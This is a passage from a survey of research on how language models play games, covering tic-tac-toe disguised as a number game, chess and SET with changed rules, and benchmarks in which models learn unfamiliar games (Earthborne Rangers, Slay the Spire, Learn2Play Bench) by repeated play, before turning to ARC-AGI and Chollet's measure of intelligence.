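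## Tic-tac-toe under disguised rules

When Pleiss and colleagues placed chess pieces at random, they made the positions unfamiliar but also harder, because the player was in check on more than half of the boards. A tester can avoid this problem by disguising the game, as in the versions of Nim with light bulbs and added stones. Every line of play stays the same, but the words and numbers in the prompt no longer match the positions a model may have memorised. If the model then plays worse, the new description must be the cause.

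### The same game with numbers

Two players take turns picking a number from 1 to 9, and each number can be picked only once. The first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. Exactly eight sets of three numbers have this sum: 1-5-9, 1-6-8, 2-4-9, 2-5-8, 2-6-7, 3-4-8, 3-5-7 and 4-5-6. When the numbers are arranged in a 3×3 magic square, these sets are the eight winning lines of tic-tac-toe.

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
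|---|---|---|
| **9** | **5** | **1** |
| **4** | **3** | **8** |

The numbers in every row, column and diagonal add up to 15, and no other three numbers in the square do. Picking a number is therefore the same as marking its cell in tic-tac-toe.

| Player | Number game | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| First | Takes 5 | X in the centre |
| Second | Takes 7 | O in the top middle |
| First | Takes 2 and now needs 8 | X in the top left, threatening a diagonal |
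| Second | Takes 8 | O in the bottom right, blocking it |
| First | Takes 4 and now needs 6 or 9 | X in the bottom left, threatening the other diagonal and the left column |
| Second | Takes 6 | O in the top right, blocking the diagonal |
| First | Takes 9 and wins with 2 + 4 + 9 | X in the middle left, completing the column |

The second player's mistake was to take 7. Any even number would have kept the game level, because the even numbers are the corners, and a corner is the right reply to the centre. Someone who knows tic-tac-toe may remember this, and even someone who has never seen the game can get a hint of it by counting winning sets. Each even number belongs to three, while 1, 3, 7 and 9 belong to only two.

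### How nine models played

In August 2026 Rada and Lisý reported a test of nine models on ordinary tic-tac-toe and four disguised versions:

- New letters: the usual grid, with B and W instead of X and O and no mention of the game's name.
- Sum to 15: the number game above.
- Sum to 30: the same game with 5 added to every number, so that players pick from 6 to 14.
- River story: players try to cross a river of width 15 in three jumps, and each jump length from 1 to 9 can go to only one player.

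Each model played 100 games per version against a program that never makes a mistake, and moved first in half of them. Neither side can force a win in tic-tac-toe, so the best possible result was a draw. The table shows how often the model chose a best move, excluding positions where every legal move is equally good, such as the empty board.

| Model | Ordinary | New letters | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River story |
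|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 87.1% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 77.9% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 92.3% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 98.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
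| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 93.7% | 95.9% |

Most scores changed little. No model did worse in the sum-to-15 version than in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý attribute this to the magic square being a well-known puzzle. Adding three numbers may also be easier for models than spotting lines on a grid written as text. Four models also scored higher in the sum-to-30 version than in ordinary tic-tac-toe, although that puzzle is much less common.

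Rada and Lisý describe performance as largely unchanged, but there were some large drops. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made mistakes on 4.4% of the scored moves in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 29.7% in the river story. Qwen 3.5 also did badly in the story, GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS had more trouble with the sum to 30, and no disguise hurt every model.

All nine models also wrote more per move in the story than in ordinary tic-tac-toe, from about 1.5 times as much for GPT-OSS to 4.4 times for GPT-5.4. They ran at high reasoning effort wherever the provider offered that setting, so the scores reflect how they play when allowed plenty of reasoning to work out the disguise.

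### Seeing through the disguise

A model that recognises tic-tac-toe can translate the numbers into squares, recall a good move and translate it back. As with Nim, Rada and Lisý therefore checked how often summaries of the models' reasoning named the game.

| Model | New letters | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 83.0% | 93.1% | 42.4% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 99.8% | 92.2% | 25.6% | 18.9% |
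| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.4% | 95.1% | 53.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.4% | 58.8% | 58.1% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.1% | 83.1% | 41.4% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 100% | 99.6% | 63.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.4% | 58.0% | 43.5% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 99.3% | 82.7% | 97.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 91.0% | 27.7% | 76.4% |

The rate averaged 86% across the nine models for the sum-to-15 version and 49% for the sum-to-30 version. Seven of the nine models named tic-tac-toe more often in the story than in the sum-to-30 version, possibly because the story kept the familiar total of 15.

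These rates probably understate recognition. GPT-5 mini named tic-tac-toe in 85.9% of summaries for the river story but in only 36.4% when the game was still three in a row on a three-by-three grid, though the plain grid is very unlikely to have been harder to recognise. A model may be less likely to mention the name when it doesn't need to translate anything.

The best evidence that a model can play well without recognising the game comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in the sum-to-30 version. It named tic-tac-toe in about a quarter of its summaries but made mistakes on less than 1% of the scored moves, so it must have played well in most of the positions where it did not mention the game. Rada and Lisý argue that if faulty memory caused the models' mistakes, play should get worse when a model no longer recognises the game. They conclude that the models' main weakness is reasoning about the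 current position.

The river story fits that argument less well. The two models that named the game least often there, Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5, also played worst. Recognising the game may have helped the other models use what they knew about tic-tac-toe. But a model that misunderstood the story would both fail to name the game and play badly. Comparing each model's moves when it named the game with its moves when it did not would help to separate these explanations.

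GPT-OSS may also have relied on familiar positions in ordinary tic-tac-toe. It drew 80 of 100 games against the perfect opponent but only 68 against a weaker search program. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker program's mistakes led to positions that are rare in training data. However, GPT-OSS lost slightly fewer games to the weaker program, nine instead of 12. It drew fewer because more games ended when it failed to give a legal move, 23 instead of eight. The other models did not show this pattern.

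### Notes from earlier games

If the weakness is in reasoning when choosing a move, useful notes in the prompt should help, as they did for GPT-5 nano. Its best notes came from a memory system that Rada and Lisý call REAPER. After each game, the model reviews every move it made and judges separately whether the move was sound and whether it affected the result. A simpler memory system labels every move in a lost game as bad, so in the short game above it would give the second player's sensible block at 8 the same label as the mistake at 7.

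After every 20 learning games, the model condenses its reviews into a list of about 20 general rules. When it next has to move, the system adds these rules to the prompt, along with the eight stored positions most similar to the current one.

The rules produced most of the benefit. Reviews alone raised GPT-5 nano's share of draws by 0.8 percentage points over the plainer memory, to 82.6%, and adding the rules raised it to 86.8%. The model played at medium reasoning effort, yet drew more often than it had at high effort without any memory (76 of 100 games). The system also makes the model plan each move in separate steps, which may explain part of that difference.

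Some of the benefit may be a kind of memorisation, in the notes instead of the model's weights. Rada and Lisý tried looking up past positions by a description in words, so that the same position would match even if its notation differed. GPT-5 nano then drew fewer games, because it described the same position in different ways and the system sometimes failed to find the stored copy. When the system searched by the exact board, it almost always found positions the model had seen before.

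Rada and Lisý tested the memory only on ordinary tic-tac-toe. If GPT-5 nano learned from ordinary games and then played the sum-to-30 version, the stored boards would no longer match, but the general rules might still help.

### Disguises in larger problems

Tic-tac-toe is small enough that a model can calculate good moves instead of remembering them. Once each player has made one move, seven squares remain, and the players can fill them in at most 5,040 orders. In Connect Four, the next eight moves alone can be played in about 5.8 million ways. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly but lost every Connect Four game against a search program. In a larger game, a model may depend more on remembered patterns, so disguising the rules could harm its play more.

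Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested the effect of disguising the rules of 35 games, including chess and checkers. They gave each model the rules in a formal logic language and asked it to work out the position after five moves. An answer counted only if every detail was right. They then replaced names in the rules, such as "cell" and "capture", with generic labels, unrelated words or random strings.

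| Model | Original names | Generic labels | Unrelated words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |

GPT-OSS lost more than three-quarters of its correct answers under every disguise, although Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss from generic labels also grew with the number of moves, from 8.9 percentage points after one move to 18.1 after ten. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so such errors have little time to build up. These tests measure whether a model can follow the rules, not whether it chooses good moves.

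In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) also tested choices, using 360 tasks that each required a full sequence of actions to reach a goal, such as pushing boxes into place or delivering packages by truck. They created new tasks, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. When they replaced all the names with random strings, the number of solved tasks fell from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, and from 157 to 93 for the open model DeepSeek-R1.

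In its reasoning, Gemini consistently identified four of the eight kinds of task despite the disguise and never identified the other four. The disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 for the kinds it identified and from 141 to 134 for the others, so recognition gave it no clear advantage. The plans for these tasks could run to more than 200 steps, so this is stronger evidence than tic-tac-toe that a recent model can do well without recognising the problem.

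### Changing the rules themselves

Any memorised strategy for tic-tac-toe remains correct when the game is disguised, but it can be wrong if the rules change. For example, if completing a line lost the game instead of winning it, a model that followed the usual advice would soon lose.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made a similar change to chess by swapping the starting squares of the knights and bishops. Moving a knight to f3, a common first move, is then illegal, but moving one to g3 is legal. They showed the models 400 short openings and asked whether each was legal. Half were legal only in normal chess and half only with the pieces swapped, so a random guess would be right 50% of the time.

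GPT-4, reasoning step by step, judged whether chess openings were legal with 87.8% accuracy under normal rules and 53.6% with the knights and bishops swapped. It still identified the swapped pieces' starting positions with 100% accuracy. Every opening that is legal in one version is illegal in the other, so repeating its answers from normal chess would have scored only 12.2%. GPT-4 apparently tried to take the swap into account but could not do so reliably.

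Wu and colleagues found a smaller drop in SET, a card game in which three cards form a set if each feature, such as colour or number, is the same on all three or different on all three. Given two cards from a set, GPT-4 had to find the third among the cards on the table. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 61% when the rule required exactly two of the three cards to share a number. The new rule also made the task somewhat harder, because the first two cards no longer fully determine the third. Two numbers are possible, and the model has to check which card is on the table.

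Worked examples in the prompt can narrow this kind of gap. In another of their tests, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. With 16 worked examples, its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%.

GPT-4 is now very old, but later studies have tested related changes on newer models. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 improved most over earlier models on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that the score of a small model, with 7 billion parameters and trained by reinforcement learning, fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when questions contained rules that contradicted what it had learned.

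Models can also apply a familiar rule that a game leaves out. One of the games Świechowski and colleagues used, *farmers*, lacked the expected rule that a player who buys a new kind of goods loses the old kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed the omission when the researchers asked about mistakes in the rules, but it behaved as though the rule were there when it had to work out the results of moves.

In all these tests the prompt states the rules, whereas in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) the player has to discover them by playing.

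## Earthborne Rangers and Learn2Play: learning an unfamiliar game by playing it

People usually play a new game badly at first and improve with a few more attempts. To test whether language models do the same, researchers have had them play an unfamiliar game several times. Any improvement has to come from the models' notes or the saved record of earlier attempts. The benchmarks in this section test improvement from one playthrough to the next, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a single game.

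Earthborne Rangers is a board game, played mostly with cards, in which the player explores a wilderness and completes missions. Epoch AI chose it because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well, and because it requires very little spatial reasoning.

### No improvement in July 2026

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports the first results. Each model received the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played the first five days of the game's story either 10 or 30 times. A playthrough takes a person two to four hours and offers 21 objectives, each worth a point. Epoch AI encouraged the models to take notes and told them that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count, so they could use the first 8 or 24 to experiment.

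Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an experienced human player's 20 points. Their scores were reasonable for beginners, since Epoch AI guessed that most newcomers would score between 0 and 8 on their first attempt. They also did somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

Their main tactical weakness was fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A deck has 24 cards, and Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula in which each round uses up one card in addition to any fatigue:

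rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The models therefore had about half as many rounds as the expert to complete objectives. They often pursued an objective without first dealing with the animals and obstacles that cause fatigue, and they did not get better at this with practice.

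The models also explored too little. Before each playthrough the player builds a deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles give 32 basic types of deck. Each model used one type in at least half of its learning playthroughs, and some used only one type throughout. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could, to get to the ones that counted. The Gemma2 models similarly explored too little in the bandit games.

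Epoch AI then gave the models a guide containing all the tactical and strategic advice that one experienced player could think of, which added between 2 and 3.5 objectives. If a lack of knowledge had been the main problem, the guide should have helped much more. The models apparently had trouble applying general advice to specific situations. Epoch AI later wrote a guide that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow. This left the models much less to work out during play, and scores rose further.

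### Better scores and some learning by October

Newer models soon did much better. The benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have averaged above the median human player and occasionally matched the best. In mid-July, Epoch AI had offered the people it recruited to play a bonus for scoring 10 or more, a level it labelled "better than AI".

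The 15 human players had a wide range of experience and were paid $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. Two dropped out. The others used a text interface to play the same digital version of the game as the models, with essentially the same information. The highest human score so far is 21 out of 21.

Epoch AI has changed its method several times, so the July scores are not directly comparable with the current ones. A model's score is now the better of the last two of its ten playthroughs, and Epoch AI repeats the whole run five times. Changing only when the harness compacts the history moved GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points.

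The most important change came on 22 September 2026, when Epoch AI banned a card that Astra had used to avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player had also exploited the card, but earlier models had played it without discovering how powerful it could be. Epoch AI wanted to measure learning about the whole game instead of whether a model finds one trick. That is reasonable, but finding a powerful use for a card whose text every model could read is also a way of turning knowledge into ability, and the main score no longer rewards it.

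The leaderboard scores for Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 all come from games without the card. The older scores predate the ban, but Epoch AI expects them to remain roughly comparable because the ban made no significant difference to several other strong models it tested.

A higher score doesn't show that a model learned from practice, since it may have started out better. Epoch AI therefore also runs each model for only two playthroughs, telling it to score as high as possible immediately, and subtracts that result from the model's result after ten playthroughs. Each result is the better of two scores, so luck doesn't favour the longer run. In July the difference was close to zero or negative. By October it was five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one version of the test, and two or three for other leading models.

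Generality Labs, an auditor hired by Epoch AI, found in July that the models failed to correct contradictions in their notes and often filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. It suggested forcing the models to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. The test therefore measures how well models learn with little help from the harness, and a harness that managed the notes might produce larger gains.

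### Slay the Spire and its sequel

Slay the Spire is a far better-known card game. The player climbs a tower, fighting by playing cards and adding new ones to the deck. As in NetHack, death ends an attempt and the next one is different, but a model may have read years of advice about which cards are strong. The sequel is much newer. It went on sale in early access, before it was finished, in March 2026, according to Godot Engine's *Slay the Spire 2*.

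Epoch AI tests models on both games in a benchmark called SpireClimb. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that the best models win more than 90% of attempts at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October that the best models had been struggling to beat the game at its basic difficulty six months earlier. As with Pokémon, most of the improvement is unlikely to come from models having read new material.

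If a model won the original more often than the sequel, that could be because it knows the original better. But the headline win rates combine the two games, and even separate rates would be hard to interpret.

*Slay the Spire 2* may be too similar to the first game to count as unfamiliar. In "After close to 140 hours with it, I think Slay the Spire 2 feels like a proper sequel", Randall disagrees with a colleague at PC Gamer who found it closer to a remake. To the extent that the colleague is right, advice about the first game would also help in the second, and similar win rates would not show that prior knowledge is unimportant.

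The hardest settings also differ. Both games have numbered difficulty levels called ascensions. The original has 20, while つきひ (2026), in *「Slay the Spire 2」のアセンション10は，最高難度に近いらしい*, describes level 10 as close to the hardest in the sequel. A lower win rate in one game could just mean its top level is harder.

The sequel also keeps changing. GosuGamers' *Slay the Spire II update targets ascension economy and top builds* describes an update that combined a month of changes to cards, balance and progression, and says more changes will follow. A model trained on text about the sequel may therefore have learned outdated versions of its cards, which could mislead it as Gemini's memory of *FireRed* did in *Pokémon Blue*.

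A fairer comparison would use a model whose training data ended before March 2026 and give it the current text of every card in both games. The tester would also have to match the two games' difficulty, for example by choosing levels at which equally experienced people win equally often.

Knowing the cards does not seem to be enough at the highest difficulty. Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究*, describes a separate study of the original *Slay the Spire* that included GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1. The models struggled in the later stages and died because they played too safely.

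Programs that learn by practising regularly win at the hardest levels, so winning there is not mainly a matter of luck. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes a program that started with almost no knowledge of Slay the Spire and played about 13.8 million games over a month on a desktop computer. It then won 90 of 100 games at level 20 with one of the game's characters. *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that a program called AlphaDefect wins about 80% of attempts at level 10 in the sequel. Both programs also look ahead before they move. But practice changes the weights of Amber Eye's network, and Amber Eye learned from more than a million times as many games as a model that plays Earthborne Rangers ten times.

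### Learn2Play Bench: games with hidden rules

Players can read the rules of Earthborne Rangers and Slay the Spire, but *Learn2Play Bench*, published by researchers at the National University of Singapore in October 2026, withholds the rules of its games. The researchers designed its 20 text games themselves, with rules that no published game uses. Some of these rules contradict common sense. In SynergyCorp, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard does not.

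The player reads a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, picks one, and sees the result. Ten of the games are the same every time. The other ten are re-shuffled between attempts, so details such as the characters, menus or layout change while the rules stay the same. The researchers scored the first five attempts at most games and the first ten at the five hardest. They ran every model three times on each game, with no memory carried over between runs.

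A score of 100 equals the best possible score for a game, or a reference score if the researchers could not prove what the best possible score was. The table shows each system's best score within a run, its average over all attempts, and its gain from the first two or three attempts to the last two or three. The five hardest games count for half of each figure. OpenCode is an open-source harness that lets a model run programs and keep files. Claude Code and Codex are similar harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI.

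| Player | Best | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
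| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Every model improved with practice. To check whether memory was responsible for the improvement, the researchers used a simple harness that erased everything after each attempt. With this harness, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gained only 0.3 points, and Claude Opus 5 lost 5.1. When the same kind of harness kept complete records of earlier attempts, Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points and Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4.

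The researchers emphasise that the best people scored higher than any model. But the table's row for the best person uses the top score among 21 to 30 students for each game separately, so it may combine the results of as many as 20 people. The average student scored lower than every model in the table except GPT-5 mini. The students also could not write programs, which some models used to work out the hidden rules.

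In the games that stay the same, successive attempts by the best three people were also less alike than those by Claude Opus 5, with a similarity score of 0.54 for the people and 0.66 for Opus 5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time (13 of 39), compared with 22% (52 of 238) for Opus 5. These rates fit the idea that people explore more, but 39 cases are too few to rule out chance.

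A model can do well at an unfamiliar game by using common sense. In Lost and Found, the player has to return lost property to its owner without revealing details that an impostor could repeat. Claude Opus 5 averaged 90.3 without any memory of earlier attempts and 87.7 with complete records of them, so it had little left to learn. In SynergyCorp, complete records raised Kimi K3's average from 19.4 to 43.1 but did not help Opus 5 in the same harness. The overall scores therefore reflect both what models learn by playing and what they already knew.

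### Why practice helped more here than in Earthborne Rangers

Some of the models are newer than the three that showed no improvement in July, but the length of the games probably matters too. When its prompt included complete records of its earlier attempts, Kimi K3 read an average of about 47,000 tokens each time it chose an action. In Earthborne Rangers, the harness compacts the history several times per playthrough, so a model can lose anything it has not written down.

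With complete records, a model can return to the evidence when a conclusion turns out to be wrong. The researchers compared these records with several systems that condense each attempt into lessons or strategies. Complete records worked best for Kimi K3, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini reached their highest scores with condensed lessons. Averaged over the three models, complete records gave the largest gains and the highest average scores, but not the highest peak scores.

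A flexible harness helped most, at least for strong models. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in Codex, a larger gap than the one between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. But GPT-5 mini scored only 34.0 in OpenCode, compared with 48.7 in the simple harness with no memory between attempts. In July, Epoch AI's informal trials of Claude Code and Codex in Earthborne Rangers had produced no significant improvement.

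### Not finding the rule

A player can fail to discover a rule because it never runs the right experiment. In Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and has to work out his tastes from what he accepts and rejects. In three of its five attempts, GPT-5 mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes and ruled out sourness, then temperature, before testing saltiness.

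A player can also stop experimenting too soon. GemForge has 11 recipes for turning raw materials into gems and combining those into more valuable ones. In one run, Claude Opus 5 used EvoTest, a system that rewrites the model's instructions after each attempt. The model combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. Before the fifth attempt, EvoTest added an instruction never to combine gems of the two higher grades, which ruled out many pairs the model had never tried. The model scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 points in its five attempts, out of a possible 791.

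The scores had levelled off before EvoTest added the instruction, so the instruction did not cause the plateau. But the instruction made the plateau harder to escape, because one of the pairs it forbade would have worked. Someone who saw only the steady scores might conclude that the model had learned the game. The auditors of the Earthborne Rangers benchmark had found a related weakness, in which models failed to correct their own notes.

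### Finding the rule and not using it

The researchers also searched the models' notes and comments for evidence that they had discovered each rule. The table compares this evidence with the best scores in GemForge. For that game, the researchers looked for five items, such as the complete list of recipes for the first grade of gem. An item counts if a model recorded all of it in at least one of its three runs.

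| System | Items found (of 5) | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 5 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenCode | 3 | 72.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 3 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 1 | 61.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 2 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenCode | 1 | 53.6 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 2 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 5 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 0 | 24.7 |
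| GPT-5 mini, OpenCode | 0 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 1 | 19.3 |

Systems that found more of the rules generally scored higher, but Claude Opus 5 found all of them in both harnesses and scored 32.1 in OpenCode and 93.9 in the other. The low score could reflect a large gap between knowing and doing, or Opus 5 may have completed its list of recipes too late to affect it, since the evidence of what a system found can come from attempts after the five that the researchers scored.

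In Ecosphere, the player stocks a sealed habitat with plants, animals and microbes and watches it for 30 simulated days. Each surviving plant-eater is worth about four points and each predator 20. Nine systems found all six general rules, including which species eat which, but their best scores ranged from 45.3 to 80.1. The rules do not directly give the right number of each species, so a player has to calculate or discover the balance. In the best solution, a single newt eats just enough shrimp for the snails to survive. The timing is uncertain here as well. For this game the researchers sometimes accepted successful play as evidence that a model knew a rule, which makes the wide range of scores more surprising.

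Haunted Inn gives the clearest example of a model that knows a rule but plans badly. The player must assign guests to eight rooms without breaking hidden taboos. Putting an actor next to a scholar causes a haunting in both rooms, and putting a guest with a lantern in the room with a mirror also causes a haunting. Claude Opus 5 wrote down both taboos, but then gave each guest the first room that seemed good, until no safe room was left for the last actor. On the next attempt, it decided to keep some rooms free for guests who would be hard to place. This new plan is better evidence of learning than the score, which rose only from 100 to 115 with a different set of guests.

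A third taboo forbids housing three or more actors. Only Kimi K3 in OpenCode and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex found all three taboos, and their best scores averaged 66.7 and 83.3 respectively. Kimi K3 with no memory between attempts could not carry rules forward, yet its best score was 100 in every run. Its average over all attempts was only 35.3, so it did not play well consistently. Some guest lists are easier to place than others, and one good night in five attempts can be enough for a high best score.

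Complete knowledge is not always necessary either. No system recorded the full map of the 20-room game Dungeon, but Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code reached the maximum score in every run, because it only had to know a good route to the treasure and the exit.

### Using the rule only in the original layout

A player can improve at a game that never changes by remembering which actions worked. When the details change, this stops helping, and the player has to generalise. The researchers therefore made a version of each of the ten re-shuffled games in which the details stayed the same every time. The table shows the average improvement in points per attempt over ten attempts.

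| System | Same details | Changing details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenCode | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

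When the details changed, Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast, while Claude Opus 5 kept most of its rate of improvement. Opus 5 without any memory had almost the same slight downward trend in both conditions, which indicates that the later versions of the games were not generally harder. With only three runs per game, the smaller differences in the table mean little. Changing the details slowed GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement in OpenCode but not in Codex, so this weakness can depend on the harness.

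SynergyCorp shows how a model can learn the wrong lesson from success. Each boss responds to different actions, and objects on the boss's desk reveal which ones. On their tenth attempt, three models faced the same new bosses and had 30 actions each. Claude Opus 5 used what it had learned about the desks, often chose an effective action immediately, and scored the maximum of 137. Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action to test each boss and scored 84. Claude Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences from the beginning and scored 67.

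Sonnet 5 could find out what a particular boss liked, but that information was useless once the boss changed. It failed to adapt because it had discovered only part of the more general rule about desks. In Poisoner, by contrast, Opus 5 worked out that the king's tastes stay the same when the menu changes. It described a safe dish by five of its features, looked for matching dishes on each new menu, and repeatedly scored 100.

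## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: grid puzzles kept secret from the models

Learn2Play Bench uses newly invented games so that no model could have read about them. François Chollet took a similar precaution in 2019 with a set of grid puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few solved examples, and the puzzles used for official scores are secret. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, calls the original set ARC-AGI-1 and the harder 2025 set ARC-AGI-2.

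### Why skill is weak evidence of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that researchers should stop judging machines by their skill at particular tasks. A person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because they must have used a general ability to learn the game. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because its engineers used their own intelligence to work out how a computer could win and then programmed that method into it.

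Developers can "buy" skill, in Chollet's term, by building knowledge into a program or by giving it more training data. His example of the second is a program that stores many situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations it could master any video game, but it would have learned nothing that helps with a different game. The table of 1,331 Nim positions works in much the same way.

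Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The formal version separates the intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces. During training, the system responds to situations from a task, receives feedback and produces a skill program, which is a fixed method for handling that task. The skill program then faces new situations without further help from the system, and its average score is its skill. The system earns credit for each task that it learns well enough. In simplified form:

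credit = value of the task × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

- Priors are the relevant information that the system has before training.
- Experience is the relevant information that it gains during training.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution goes beyond the simplest program that handles the training situations.
- The value of the task reflects how much the evaluators care about it.

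The system's intelligence is its average credit over a chosen range of tasks. *ARCLE* (2024) restates the formula and notes that this average rises with generalisation difficulty and falls as priors and experience increase. If two systems learn equally difficult tasks equally well, but one needs twice as much prior knowledge and experience in total, that one gets half the credit.

Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no general method can calculate. The formula is therefore more useful for designing a test than for calculating a score. A designer can give every solver the same few examples and choose tasks that require only a small, known set of priors.

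### Core knowledge

For the priors, Chollet chose what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the basic assumptions that people seem to be born with or acquire very early:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and act to achieve them.
- Small quantities can be counted, compared, added and subtracted.
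- Space has distances, directions, and an inside and an outside.

The puzzles are meant to require no other knowledge. They use no words, arrows or pictures of cats, because people have to learn what those mean. Chollet acknowledged that psychologists have not settled the exact list.

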